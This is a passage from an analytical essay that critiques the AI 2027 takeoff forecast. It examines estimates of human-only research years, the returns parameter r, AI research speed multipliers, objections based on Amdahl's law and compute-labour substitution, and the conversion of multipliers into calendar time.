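They add about half a jump for all the tasks outside AI research, because they expect much of an SIAR's skill to carry over to other fields. They offer no measurement for this. They raise the total from 1.25 jumps to 1.5 because they expect r to be "increasing". They presumably mean that r will fall, as they write elsewhere, since a rising r would make the later jumps easier. The 80% interval runs from 0.3 to 7.5 jumps.

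With median inputs, the stock is 15 years at the SAR and 33.75 at the SIAR, so one jump multiplies it by 2.25. One and a half jumps multiply it by 2.25^1.5, or 3.375, which brings it to about 114 years, so the gap is about 80 human-only years. With 1.25 jumps, the gap would be about 59 years. The simulation draws x and the number of jumps from their full distributions instead of using the medians, and gives a median gap of 95 years.

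The published interval of 2.4 to 1,000,000 years comes from compounding. The stock grows by the factor (S + x)/S once on the way to the SAR, twice more to the SIAR and three more times to ASI, so with 1.5 jumps the final stock is

stock at ASI = S × ((S + x)/S)⁶

When S is 10, the sixth power turns moderate uncertainty about x into enormous uncertainty about the last gap. The gap is about 4 years if x is 1 year, 80 years if x is 5, and about 18,000 years if x is 25. The number of jumps matters just as much because it is part of the exponent. With 7.5 jumps, the gap is almost 15,000 years if x is 5 and about 60 billion years if x is 25.

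These extreme combinations are rare, but a tenth of the simulated gaps are longer than a million years. The first gap also correlates strongly with x in the simulation (0.8), so when the first gap is long, the later ones tend to be long too. The million years thus comes from repeatedly multiplying a guess about a few years of research, and probably no one has a separate reason to expect it.

The formula may also be too optimistic because it keeps r constant. The authors accept that r should fall as software approaches its limits, but expect little effect "on short timescales". Even if takeoff lasts only a few months, the calculation increases the research stock from 15 to 114 years' worth of work. If r falls because good ideas run out, finding them faster won't prevent the fall.

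A limit on software efficiency would have a much larger effect. If each step multiplies the value of an AI's work by about 5, the six steps from the automated median researcher to ASI multiply it by more than 15,000. Epoch AI's economic model of automation, *GATE* (2025), caps software efficiency at 10,000 times today's level by default. If doubling efficiency were worth as much as doubling the value of the AI's work, progress would stop before ASI, and the human-only years would be infinite. Kokotajlo and Lifland think this limit is far too low, and Davidson's model allows a factor of a trillion.

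### The dispute over r

The formula does not need a value for r. The same returns apply to the step already taken and to the steps ahead, so r cancels out as long as it stays constant. Kokotajlo and Lifland calculate r afterwards. According to their survey of researchers, going from median to best makes progress about 5 times faster, which is 2.3 doublings. Growth in the stock from 10 to 15 is 0.58 doublings, and dividing 2.3 by 0.58 gives an r of about 4.

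Tom Davidson's best guess for r was 2 in 2022, and he later lowered it to 1.2. Most of the debate is about whether r exceeds 1. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* explains that when AI does its own research, progress speeds up if r is above 1 and gradually slows down if r is below 1. Estimates of human-only years depend on the exact value of r, even when everyone agrees that it is above 1.

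Researchers usually estimate r as the ratio λ/β, where λ measures how much faster research goes when more people work on it at once, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) relies on a 2024 study by Erdil and colleagues, which it describes as the most detailed to date. They found an r of 0.83 for computer chess, with a standard error of 0.15. *GATE* uses the same study for its typical value of 1.25 across several kinds of software.

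Newer estimates are also well below 4. Ho and Whitfill used the number of published papers to measure research effort in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Their central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, and the highest is 1.89 for language models (90% interval 1.07 to 3.21). Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, compared growth in AI efficiency with growth in staff at AI companies and got 1.07 (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52).

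One can also run the formula from r instead of x. If a fivefold improvement separates the median researcher from the SAR and the stock starts at 10 years, r determines both gaps:

| r | Source | Years from median researcher to SAR | Years from SAR to SIAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 4 | Kokotajlo and Lifland | 5 | 19 |
| 2 | Davidson, 2022 | 12 | 89 |
| 1.89 | Ho and Whitfill, language models | 13 | 105 |
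| 1.2 | Davidson, later estimate | 28 | 520 |
| 1.07 | Tadepalli, efficiency | 35 | 870 |
| 0.83 | Erdil and colleagues, chess | 60 | 3,300 |

At the measured values of r, the second gap is at least five times as long as the median forecast. But there are good reasons not to take these longer gaps literally.

Paper counts miss ideas from other fields. Ho and Whitfill's example is residual connections, which came to language models largely from computer vision. Counting only one company's staff and computing power leaves out academic research. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than the AI companies, so including it would lower the measured growth in effort and raise r.

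Also, r may be the wrong parameter for a human staff of fixed size, because it includes λ, which reflects how badly researchers get in each other's way as their number grows. Each doubling of the staff's accumulated work, after allowing for past duplication, improves software by 1/β doublings, so only β matters from then on.

Using 1/β instead of r can change the estimate greatly. In the default settings of *GATE*, λ is 0.4 and β is 0.32, so r is 1.25, but 1/β is about 3.1, not far from the 4 in the takeoff forecast. With a stock of 10 years, a return of 1.25 gives a gap of 440 years, while 3.1 gives 30. Chan and colleagues, however, average the estimates of Ho and Whitfill and get a β of 1.01, which would put 1/β at about 1 and the gap at over 1,000 years. We therefore can't estimate the gap from published values of r without a reliable estimate of β.

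### Measuring progress up as well as down

Kokotajlo and Lifland also favor a higher r because they distrust efficiency data, which measure progress by how much less computing power new algorithms need to match an old AI. One could instead ask how much more computing power the algorithms of 2015 would need to match an AI from 2025. If the old algorithms level off below the 2025 AI however much computing power they get, the answer is infinite. Davidson doubles his estimate of r to allow for new capabilities, but Kokotajlo and Lifland think this is not enough.

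The direction of measurement can change the size of the measured gain. Chan and colleagues point out that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains when training uses a lot of computing power but fairly small ones when it uses little. Someone who tested it only at the scale of older systems would miss most of the improvement.

The same example is also evidence against a high r. If the transformer's gains appear only as computing power grows, then some of the progress that the estimates attribute to software is due to hardware. A staff with a fixed supply of chips would gain less from such discoveries. Chan and colleagues conclude that this effect biases existing estimates of r upward for a period without growth in computing power, which is the situation that human-only years describe.

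Ho and Whitfill add that switching from efficiency to intelligence could change r in either direction. Twice the intelligence might be worth far more than twice the researchers, which would raise r. But intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than effective compute (computing power adjusted for better software), which would lower r.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives some support to Kokotajlo and Lifland. He notes that models based on efficiency describe growth in the amount of AI labour, not in its intelligence. He considers them something of a lower bound, because AIs could also work on becoming more intelligent whenever that helped more. But we cannot tell from this whether r should be 2 or 4.

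Tadepalli estimates progress in capability and efficiency separately. He defines capability as the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all, and infers its growth from METR's data on the length of tasks AI can complete. Efficiency is how much research AI can do with a given amount of computing power on the tasks it can already do. He estimates returns of 3.45 for capability, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22, and 1.07 for efficiency.

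One figure is close to 4 and the other to Davidson's 1.2, but this does not mean both camps are right, because in this model fast progress of one kind cannot make up for slow progress of the other. If AI becomes able to do more tasks without becoming more efficient, the company has to spread the same chips over more work. Efficiency has the lower returns in 80% of the simulations.

It is also unclear which figure applies after an SAR exists. AI can then do every research task, so it can improve only by doing the tasks better or more cheaply. Tadepalli counts both as efficiency, because he assumes that quality and cost are interchangeable within a single task. Under that assumption, the later gaps depend on the return of 1.07.

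Kokotajlo and Lifland would probably reject this assumption for research taste. Tadepalli rejects it for research as a whole. He finds it implausible that any number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. If the same is true of a single task, such as deciding which experiment to run next, then 1.07 is too low for the later gaps. It may be about right if many weaker attempts can replace one excellent decision, but nobody seems to have measured whether they can.

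Ho and Whitfill calculate that limits on computing power for experiments could cut the effective returns to a third, which would bring all their estimates below 1. But this reduction applies when the number of AI researchers grows and the number of chips does not. The human staff in the no-AI programme stays the same size, and Kokotajlo and Lifland already include AI's waiting time for experiments in the multiplier. Cutting r by two thirds in the formula for human-only years would count the same limit twice.

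Experiments could settle part of this dispute. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets to see how much less they discover with fewer chips, and testing whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. To measure progress at larger scales, researchers could train old algorithms with far more computing power than their inventors had. The most informative tests would need as much computing power as the largest training runs, so only a few companies could run them.

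## Estimating how much AI speeds up the research

The progress multiplier, the number the human-only years are divided by, is no easier to estimate than the years themselves. Kokotajlo and Lifland based the multiplier of 5 for a superhuman coder (SC) on a list of guessed savings, and the 25 for a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) mostly on small surveys. They then scaled up the 25 to get 250 for a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) and 2,000 for artificial superintelligence (ASI), using one survey answer about how far the best researchers outperform average ones. Any error in the 25 therefore carries over to both later figures.

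### Why much faster coding gives only a fivefold speedup

Kokotajlo and Lifland divide AI research into choosing experiments and carrying them out. Choosing includes coming up with ideas, ranking them and interpreting the results. An SC matches the best humans at carrying out experiments, which means coding, running and monitoring them.

The superhuman coder's speed, skill and number of copies together make coding an estimated 100 times faster. Coding then takes almost no time, but waiting for experiments to finish and deciding what to run next take about as long as before.

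Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, gives the speedup of a whole process when only part of it gets faster. If coding takes a share p of the research cycle and becomes 100 times faster, the cycle becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/100)

times faster. For a speedup of 5, coding would have to take up 81% of the cycle. In Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, researchers described coding and debugging as more time-consuming than forming hypotheses and planning. But the cycle also includes the wait for experiments, so 81% is probably too high.

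Kokotajlo and Lifland get to 5 in another way. They argue that cheap, fast coding would let a company learn more from the chips it already has:

| Effect of cheap, fast coding | Guessed speedup |
|---|---|
| Flexible priorities | 1.5 to 3 |
| Smaller experiments where possible | 1.2 to 2 |
| Less waste | 1.2 to 2 |
| Fancier experiments | 1.1 to 1.5 |
| Less diversity among the coders | 0.8 to 1 |
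| Combined | 5.8 (90% interval 3.4 to 10) |

Flexible priorities contribute the most. Suppose a company's most valuable team normally gets 20% of the chips. Giving the team all the chips today might make it only 1.5 times faster, because they would be mostly idle while the team wrote code. With an SC, the next experiment would be ready almost as soon as the last one ended, so the team could work about 5 times faster. The company as a whole would gain less than that, since its other projects would be delayed.

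The company could also favour research that needs little computing power, such as building complicated scaffolds, the software around a model that helps it carry out long tasks. It would waste less computing power because SCs could check for bugs before each experiment and monitor it as it ran, whereas companies now often leave medium-sized experiments running overnight unmonitored. Experiments could also test more variables at once. However, copies of one AI share blind spots, though they could still ask a human colleague.

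The authors lower the result from 5.8 to 5 because a similar list gives an implausibly high figure for the SAR, even though their list leaves out some benefits, such as the SC's help in choosing experiments. Every range in the table is a guess, and the 90% interval covers only uncertainty about the items on the list. Without flexible priorities, the combined speedup would be about 2.8.

Second Thoughts objects that automating 80% of an engineer's work would produce much less than a fivefold speedup, since progress also depends on chips and data. A fivefold speedup would require automating much more of the work or having some other advantage, such as choosing better experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland's list includes one such advantage, better use of the chips, so the figure of 5 depends on whether fast coding saves that much computing power.

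### Three estimates for a superhuman AI researcher

An SAR also takes over the choice of experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland project that OpenBrain will have computing power equal to 10 million of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2027. With 5% of that computing power, the company could run 200,000 copies of the SAR, which would do the work of about 50,000 agents, each 30 times faster than the best human researcher. The company would otherwise have about 1,700 researchers.

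The authors estimated the resulting speedup in three ways:

| Method | Estimated multiplier | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| List of savings, as for the SC | 417 | 130 to 1,900 |
| Step-by-step scenario based on surveys | 26 | 8 to 139 |
| Interviews with five researchers, adjusted | 24 | 5 to 112 |

The list of savings starts with the SC's multiplier of 5 and adds further gains, such as better research taste because the SARs can think more (2 to 8) and better (1.5 to 5). The result of 417 was rejected because it "feels too high".

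The interviews give a better reason to reject it. Forethought interviewed five researchers, who estimated both the overall speedup from AI and the speedup from each cause. According to Kokotajlo and Lifland, the separate estimates multiplied to about 14 on average, while the direct estimates averaged about 5 (both are geometric means). Multiplying probably counts some savings twice. If a company stops a bad experiment after an hour, it can't save the remaining hours again by making the experiment smaller.

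This problem also affects the SC's multiplier of 5.8, which comes only from such a list. If the list overstates the speedup by as much as the interviewees' separate estimates did, the multiplier should be about 2.

**The step-by-step scenario.** The first step replaces every human researcher with a digital copy that works 30 times faster. The company has no more chips than before, so each copy gets a thirtieth of the computing power per hour of its own subjective time. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that researchers with a tenth of their current computing power would work at 40% of their current pace, and extend this to a thirtieth:

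0.4^(log 30 / log 10) ≈ 22%

Working 30 times faster at 22% efficiency makes progress about 7 times faster. (The formula actually gives 26%, and a speedup of almost 8, but the difference is small compared with the uncertainty about the 40%.)

The remaining steps turn these copies into SARs. Having 30 times as many of them multiplies the speed by another 3 (90% interval 1.5 to 6). This estimate comes from brainstorming what the extra workers could do, such as putting more thought into each experiment or working on theory, which needs few chips. Raising every copy to the level of the best researcher multiplies the speed by 2.5. Lost diversity then roughly halves it, a much larger reduction than for the SC, because the SARs are mostly copies of one another and do all the research. All the steps together give a speedup of 26.

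AIs do not sleep, so a copy that works 30 times faster gets through perhaps 60 or 100 times as much work in a day. Lifland would therefore raise the estimate from 7 to about 10. Kokotajlo kept it at 7, partly because the two had asked researchers only about a tenfold cut in computing power and did not want to extrapolate much further.

In Forethought's scenario, there are 30 faster copies of each employee, and computing power keeps growing as usual. The researchers interviewed estimated that AI would then progress at 1.5 to 20 times the current pace, with an average of about 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland double that average because about half of current progress comes from computing power, which the copies would not speed up. They then apply the same factor of 2.5 for replacing the copies with SARs, which gives about 24.

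They were surprised that the two survey-based methods gave such similar answers, and settled on 25. But the methods agree less than those answers suggest. Before adjustments, both describe the same company, with 30 copies of each employee working 30 times faster, yet the speedup is 21 in the step-by-step scenario and 10 in the interviews. Both methods then apply the same 2.5 adjustment, and only the step-by-step scenario subtracts anything for lost diversity. Subtracting the same loss from the interview estimate would lower it from 24 to about 12.

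### What such small surveys can support

The assumption that researchers with a tenth of the chips would work at 40% of their pace comes from two informal polls. On Twitter, 185 people estimated how much faster their research would go with ten times more computing power. About a quarter said less than 1.2 times as fast, 37% said more than twice as fast, and the rest fell in between. This is the largest of the surveys, but its respondents were self-selected, and they estimated the effect of having more computing power, while the scenario depends on the effect of having less.

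The other poll, on Slack, asked six AI safety researchers about both. The median answer was 1.18 times the current speed with ten times the computing power, and 0.6 times with a tenth of it. The second median comes from five people, one of whom gave separate answers for theoretical and empirical work, both of which were counted. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered the 0.6 to 0.4 because they think researchers at the leading companies depend more on computing power.

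This adjustment greatly changes the estimated speedups. The original 0.6 would give a speedup of 14 for the first step of the scenario and a multiplier of about 52 for the SAR. The lowest answer in the poll, 0.2, would give about 3 and about 10.

The answers also suggest that computing power matters more as it gets scarcer, because a tenfold increase raises the speed by only 18% while a tenfold cut reduces it by 40%. If so, going from a tenth of the computing power to a thirtieth would slow research more than the formula assumes, and the first step is somewhat too optimistic.

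Between November 2024 and March 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland got estimates from eight friends who were working or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Each estimated how many times faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as its best researcher than if everyone were as good as its median one. The median answer was 6.25, while Kokotajlo and Lifland had earlier guessed 4. They assume that raising everyone from today's mix of ability to the level of the best researcher would bring half of this gain on a log scale, which makes research 2.5 times as fast (the square root of 6.25).

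Friends of the authors may well share their views on AI, so this is not a neutral sample. Someone from the AI 2027 side wrote in the discussion of *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* that a larger survey, not yet public, had given similar results, though its respondents had less time and may have misunderstood the definitions.

Such small surveys would be imprecise even with good sampling. If Forethought had picked its five interviewees at random, there would be a 94% chance that the median answer among all such researchers lay between their lowest and highest answers, 1.5 and 20. That would still be a range of opinion about a situation nobody has experienced, and in METR's first experiment, developers misjudged their own speedup even on work they had just done. The surveys are a reason to doubt 417, but they can't distinguish 25 from 10 or 50.

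### Extending a survey answer beyond the human range

For the SIAR, Kokotajlo and Lifland use another answer from the same eight people, that research taste alone accounted for a factor of 3.25 between a company of its best researchers and one of its median researchers. They use this figure instead of 6.25 because they expect engineering to matter less once AIs do it so well.

Since an SIAR is two median-to-best steps above an SAR, the factor applies twice:

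25 × 3.25² ≈ 250

The distance from SIAR to ASI is 1.25 times as long, which would raise the multiplier by a factor of 10^1.25, or about 18, to about 4,400. The paper lowers the 18 to 8, without a calculation, on the expectation that returns to research will fall, which gives a multiplier of 2,000.

Because the calculation squares the survey answer, a small error in the answer can change the result a lot. The SIAR's multiplier is 100 if the true factor for taste is 2, and 625 if it is 5. A commenter on the Amdahl's Law post thought the best employee at an AI company was probably 10 times better at using computing power than the median one, which would make the multiplier 2,500.

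The larger assumption is that taste keeps improving at the same rate beyond the best humans. If skill within the company follows a lognormal distribution, the best of 1,700 researchers is a little over three standard deviations above the median, while an SIAR is about ten above it, a level no known researcher has come near.

Kokotajlo and Lifland see no sign that returns to research taste flatten near the top of the human range. They think median researchers at leading AI companies have at least 3 times the taste of the median AI researcher worldwide, while the average person could hardly do AI research. They argue that it would be a strange coincidence if the best human alive today were exactly at the limit. If there were 1,000 or a million Earths, somebody would probably have even better taste, perhaps 10 times better, and human minds are only a small part of all possible minds. Overall,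 they expect that AIs could become at least 1,000 times better than the best humans at choosing experiments.

The coincidence argument is persuasive, but it only shows that the limit is probably somewhere above the best human. It is as consistent with a factor of 2 as with a factor of 1,000. The paper calls this part of its reasoning highly speculative, and says that the story would be much the same if the multiplier levelled off at 1,000.

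### The objection from Amdahl's law

Steve Newman, who wrote the Amdahl's Law post and the later Second Thoughts analysis, doubted that such speedups were possible. Under Amdahl's law, the steps that AI does not speed up limit the overall speedup. If those steps take 10% of the time, research can go at most 10 times faster. For a speedup of 2,000, they could take at most 0.05% of the original time, or 72 seconds of a 40-hour week.

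Newman called the forecast's assumption "pricing to perfection" because AI research includes much more than experiments. People also collect and clean data, design evaluations, manage training runs and test for safety. He imagined 200 such activities, each making up at least 0.1% of the work. If AI were hardly better than people at ten of them, those ten would make up at least 1% of the work and limit the speedup to 100 times, however good the AI was at the other 190.

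Kokotajlo and Lifland had already answered a simpler version of this objection. The pace of progress depends on how many experiments a company completes and how much it learns from each one, and Amdahl's law limits only the number of experiments. Suppose carrying out experiments takes half of all research time and AI doesn't speed it up. The company can then complete at most twice as many experiments. But if AI chooses experiments that each yield ten times as much knowledge, progress is ten times faster even if no step takes less time.

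Newman replied that progress is not simply the product of these two factors, since better experiments do not make up for bad data or poor evaluations. He also expected AI to learn to carry out experiments well before it learned to choose them. Someone from the AI 2027 side answered that research taste does not depend on many separate activities, and that there were early signs of AI acquiring it. This has since gained some support from studies cited by Chan and colleagues, in which AI sometimes predicted better than experts which research ideas would succeed.

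In the Second Thoughts analysis, Newman considered how AI might speed up research 2,500-fold. AI could choose experiments 10 times better, learn 5 times as much from each, avoid the bugs that now ruin half of them, and use 25 times less computing power per experiment. These factors multiply to 2,500, and none of them requires faster coding or thinking. Newman said that any one of them would be remarkable.

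Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gave a different reply, which changed Newman's mind. He pointed out that each milestone refers to the AI's weakest relevant skill, so an SAR must already be good at whatever would otherwise slow the research down. Another reply in the thread applied this to Newman's ten activities. Even if an SAR were only slightly better than people at them, it would do them 30 times faster, which would raise the limit from 100 to 3,000.

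On this reading, Newman's real disagreement is with the estimates of human-only years. If an SAR has to be good at everything AI research involves, people may need much longer to build one. In *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Newman withdrew his claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress after each milestone, and wrote that he might raise those estimates instead. He still found the largest multipliers hard to accept, partly because the supplies of chips, human data and human experts would hardly grow.

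### Counting a bottleneck once

A forecaster can account for a missing skill in either the human-only years or the multiplier. Suppose people would need 4 years to get from an SC to an AI with every skill of an SAR except judging messy, subjective work, and 3 more years to add that skill. Research goes 5 times faster during the 4 years, 10 times faster during the 3 years, and 25 times faster once the AI has the skill. The next gap, to an SIAR, is 19 years. The total calendar time is then

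4/5 + 3/10 + 19/25 ≈ 1.9 years

One forecaster might call the AI an SAR only once it has the missing skill. The first gap is then 7 years and the SAR's multiplier is 25. Another might call it an SAR after 4 years, move the other 3 years into the next gap, and use a multiplier of 10 until the AI has the skill. Both forecasters get 1.9 years.

But a forecaster who makes the first gap 7 years and keeps the SAR's multiplier at 10 for the next 19 years gets 3 years, because the missing skill is counted twice, in the longer gap and in the lower multiplier. A forecaster who makes the first gap 4 years and uses a multiplier of 25 immediately gets less than 1.6 years, because the missing skill then adds no time.

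Kokotajlo and Lifland may have left some skills out of both numbers. Their multiplier of 25 assumes an AI that can do everything, but their estimate of the first gap mostly considers what a good research scientist needs. Newman thought 1.5 to 10 years was unreasonably short if an SAR needed the full range of skills. One of the forecasters replied that this probably matters less than Newman believed, because he expected AI's abilities to become more even and research taste to carry over between fields. He also admitted he had put little effort into defining the range of activities.

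Settling this would require a complete list of what goes into building a better model, and Newman knew of none. A commenter drafted six categories, from algorithm research to buying chips and arranging power.

They also seem to have counted one slowdown twice. They use the expected fall in returns to research both to lengthen the last gap from 1.25 to 1.5 jumps and to lower ASI's multiplier from about 4,400 to 2,000. But ASI is defined by a fixed level of skill. If ideas get harder to find, reaching that level takes longer, but an ASI that has reached it is no worse at research. The effect on the forecast is small, because the multiplier gets close to its final value only at the very end.

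Some delays take as long for AIs as for people, and these should be accounted for only in the multiplier. If the 19 years included four training runs of three months each, an AI that did everything else 25 times faster would need 18/25 of a year plus one full year, or about 1.7 years. The correct multiplier would therefore be 11. Dividing 19 by 25 gives only nine months, because it treats each training run as taking less than four days. Kokotajlo and Lifland largely avoid this problem by assuming that OpenBrain generally continues to train its existing models after the SC instead of starting from scratch. One commenter on Newman's post added that large training runs also depend on technicians to replace broken chips and cables, which an SAR can't do because it has no hands.

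### Whether research labour can replace experiments

Another commenter tested Newman's argument on pure mathematics, which needs almost no computing power. The commenter would expect mathematics to progress more than 1,000 times faster if someone made a billion copies of each of the 1,000 best mathematicians and ran them 1,000 times faster, even though mathematics also involves many different activities. An argument against such speedups in AI research therefore has to depend on something that mathematicians do not need, most obviously computing power for experiments. The researchers Forethought interviewed also thought this would probably be the bottleneck, though Forethought adds that AI could get significantly more out of each experiment.

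Economists describe this problem with the elasticity of substitution, usually written σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, labour and computing power are substitutes, and enough extra labour can make up for a fixed supply of chips. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and extra labour eventually stops helping. The usual formula is

research effort = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

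where K is computing power, L is labour and γ is the weight of computing power.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from how much OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek increased their computing power per employee as computing became cheaper relative to wages. Their data cover 27 company-years between 2014 and 2024.

Two ways of measuring computing power gave contradictory estimates of σ. Measuring it directly gave 2.58 (standard error 0.34), which makes labour and computing power strong substitutes. Measuring it by the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models gave −0.10 (standard error 0.18). σ cannot be negative in the model, but this estimate is indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without more experiments.

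The two results differ because the largest models kept growing. Computing power became much cheaper and companies used far more of it per employee, which looks like substitution of computing power for labour. But the cost of an experiment near the size of the largest models rose faster than wages, and companies did not replace such experiments with labour.

The data are too weak to choose between the two models. Whitfill and Wu did not know how much computing power each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the company used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. They point out that this assumption keeps the number of large experiments constant over time, so their second estimate could be badly wrong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a very different estimate for OpenAI in 2024,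 in which experiments took 90% of research and development computing and final training runs took 10%.

The result for substitutes is also less stable than Whitfill and Wu suggest. They describe the results of their robustness checks as qualitatively similar in all cases, but when they calculated the price of computing power differently, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the dividing line between substitutes and complements.

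Putting these values into the formula gives the multipliers for a 900-fold increase in labour (30 × 30), as in Forethought's scenario, with the number of chips held constant. The last column gives computing power a weight of two thirds because Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models.

| σ | Source | Speedup, equal weights | Speedup, computing power two thirds |
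|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Whitfill and Wu, large experiments (rounded up) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | Illustration | 2 | 1.5 |
| 0.89 | Whitfill and Wu, other computing prices | 15 | 6 |
| 1 | Illustration | 30 | 10 |
| 2.58 | Whitfill and Wu, computing power | 300 | 160 |

For the same increase in labour, Kokotajlo and Lifland's step-by-step scenario gives a speedup of 21, and the interviews give 10. These speedups correspond to values of σ between about 0.8 and 1.2, well inside the range that Whitfill and Wu leave open, so their study neither supports nor rules out a multiplier of 25.

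Research from 2026 has not narrowed the range. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the 2025 findings inconclusive and list no other estimate. They say it is still unclear whether researchers need more computing power for experiments as training runs grow, the point on which the two models differ. Tadepalli accepts that experiments could be a strong complement to labour but leaves them out of his model.

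Any estimate from past data would also be of limited use for SIARs, because the formula describes adding researchers of the same quality, whereas Kokotajlo and Lifland's largest multipliers come from better researchers. In Whitfill and Wu's second model, if researchers can learn about large models from experiments a thousandth of the size, the same chips provide 1,000 times as many useful experiments. Whitfill and Wu treat this ability as fixed, but an AI with much better taste might improve it, and then even a σ of zero would not put a fixed limit on progress.

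Kokotajlo and Lifland cite the very high salaries of top researchers as further evidence that talent matters when computing power is limited. But if labour and chips were complements, a company with a huge number of chips would also pay a lot for someone who uses them well. The salaries show that good researchers are valuable at companies with plenty of chips, but not whether more researchers could make up for a shortage of chips.

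A commenter on Newman's follow-up tried to make the large multipliers more intuitive by considering a slowdown instead. The commenter's example was an AI company with OpenAI's chips but only 300 employees, all as good as the median American machine-learning engineer and thinking 100 times slower. The commenter argued that this company would surely progress far more slowly than OpenAI, and asked why faster, better and more numerous researchers shouldn't speed up progress just as much.

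The symmetry holds only if labour and computing power are fairly good substitutes. With σ at 0.5 and equal weights, cutting labour to a hundredth makes research about 50 times slower, while increasing it a hundredfold makes research only twice as fast, because the fast company would keep running out of chips. The slow company would have far more than it could use. Respondents to the Slack poll expected to lose much more from a tenfold cut in computing power than they would gain from a tenfold increase, which suggests a strong asymmetry, though the commenter doubted there was one.

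Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies run an experiment in which teams get randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power. This would be expensive, but using AI labour in place of people would make it cheaper. The cheapest option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If their estimated speedup from doubling both were greater than the product of the speedups from doubling each alone, their answers would suggest that researchers and computing power are complements.

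## Turning human-only years into calendar time

Each progress multiplier describes one AI at one moment, but a company crossing the gap between two milestones keeps replacing its AI with a better one. Lifland's round-number example on AXRP holds the multiplier at 5, so three human-only years take a little over seven months. If the multiplier instead climbs from 5 to 25 over those three human-only years, they take only about three and a half months. A forecaster converting human-only years into dates therefore has to decide how the multiplier rises between milestones, as well as where it starts and ends.

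### A multiplier that rises during the crossing

Dividing a gap's human-only years by the average of the two speed multipliers underestimates the calendar time. Suppose a company does the first 2 years of a 4-year gap at 5 times human speed and the other 2 years at 25 times. The first half takes 2/5 of a year and the second takes 2/25, for a total of 0.48 years. The company's average speed is 8.3 times human speed, well below the midpoint of 15, because it spends five sixths of the time on the slower half.

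Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation raises the multiplier gradually instead of all at once. According to a footnote, the interpolation is exponential, so the multiplier grows by the same percentage over equal intervals. Halfway through a rise from 5 to 25, it is about 11, because it grows by a factor of about 2.2 in each half.

Let H be the human-only years in the gap, a the multiplier at the start and b the multiplier at the end. Once the company has covered a share f of the gap, its multiplier is

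m(f) = a × (b/a)^f

A thin slice of the gap, df, contains H × df human-only years and takes H × df / m(f) calendar years. Adding up the slices from f = 0 to f = 1 gives the calendar time T:

T = H × ∫ df / m(f) = H × (1/a − 1/b) / ln(b/a)

Ord uses the same kind of sum for intelligence explosions in general. The time needed to reach any level of capability is the sum of the times for each small gain, and each of those times is the size of the gain divided by the speed of progress at that point.

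For the gap from superhuman coder (SC) to superhuman AI researcher (SAR), H is 4, a is 5 and b is 25. The formula gives 4 × 0.16 / 1.61, or 0.40 calendar years. The four human-only years take 60, 40, 27 and 18 calendar days, in that order.

The same calculation for all three gaps, including those to the superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) and artificial superintelligence (ASI), gives:

| Gap | Human-only years | Multiplier | Average multiplier over the gap | Calendar years, formula | Calendar years, published median |
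|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC to SAR | 4 | 5 to 25 | 10 | 0.40 | 0.3 |
| SAR to SIAR | 19 | 25 to 250 | 64 | 0.30 | 0.3 |
| SIAR to ASI | 95 | 250 to 2,000 | 594 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The small mismatch in the first row comes from the 15% chance that the first SC is already an SAR. Including that chance lowers the median to about 3.4 human-only years, which convert to 0.34 calendar years.

### Equal steps of progress or equal steps of time

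The formula assumes that the multiplier rises with the share of the work done. The forecast's main text says something different, that the simulation interpolates the speedup "over time". If the multiplier instead grew by the same percentage every day, the calendar time would be

T = H × ln(b/a) / (b − a)

This is always shorter, because the fast days at the end cover most of the gap. Two extreme cases show how much the choice could matter: the company keeps its old multiplier until it reaches the next milestone, or it has the new multiplier from the first day.

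| Gap | Old multiplier throughout | Rising with progress | Rising with time | New multiplier throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC to SAR | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| SAR to SIAR | 0.76 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| SIAR to ASI | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Total | 1.9 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.28 |

The published medians for the two later gaps, 0.3 and 0.16 years, match a multiplier that rises with progress and rule out one that rises with time. For the gap from SC to SAR, the median fits either rule after rounding, but the 90th percentile fits only the first. Kokotajlo and Lifland give that percentile as 0.95 years. Their distribution for the human-only years implies 0.93 to 0.96 years if the multiplier rises with progress and less than 0.8 if it rises with time.

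The AI Futures Project later described a similar rule in the companion forecast, which covers the years before the SC. Under that rule, an AI halfway to the SC in factors of ten of effective compute was also halfway there in the logarithm of its multiplier.

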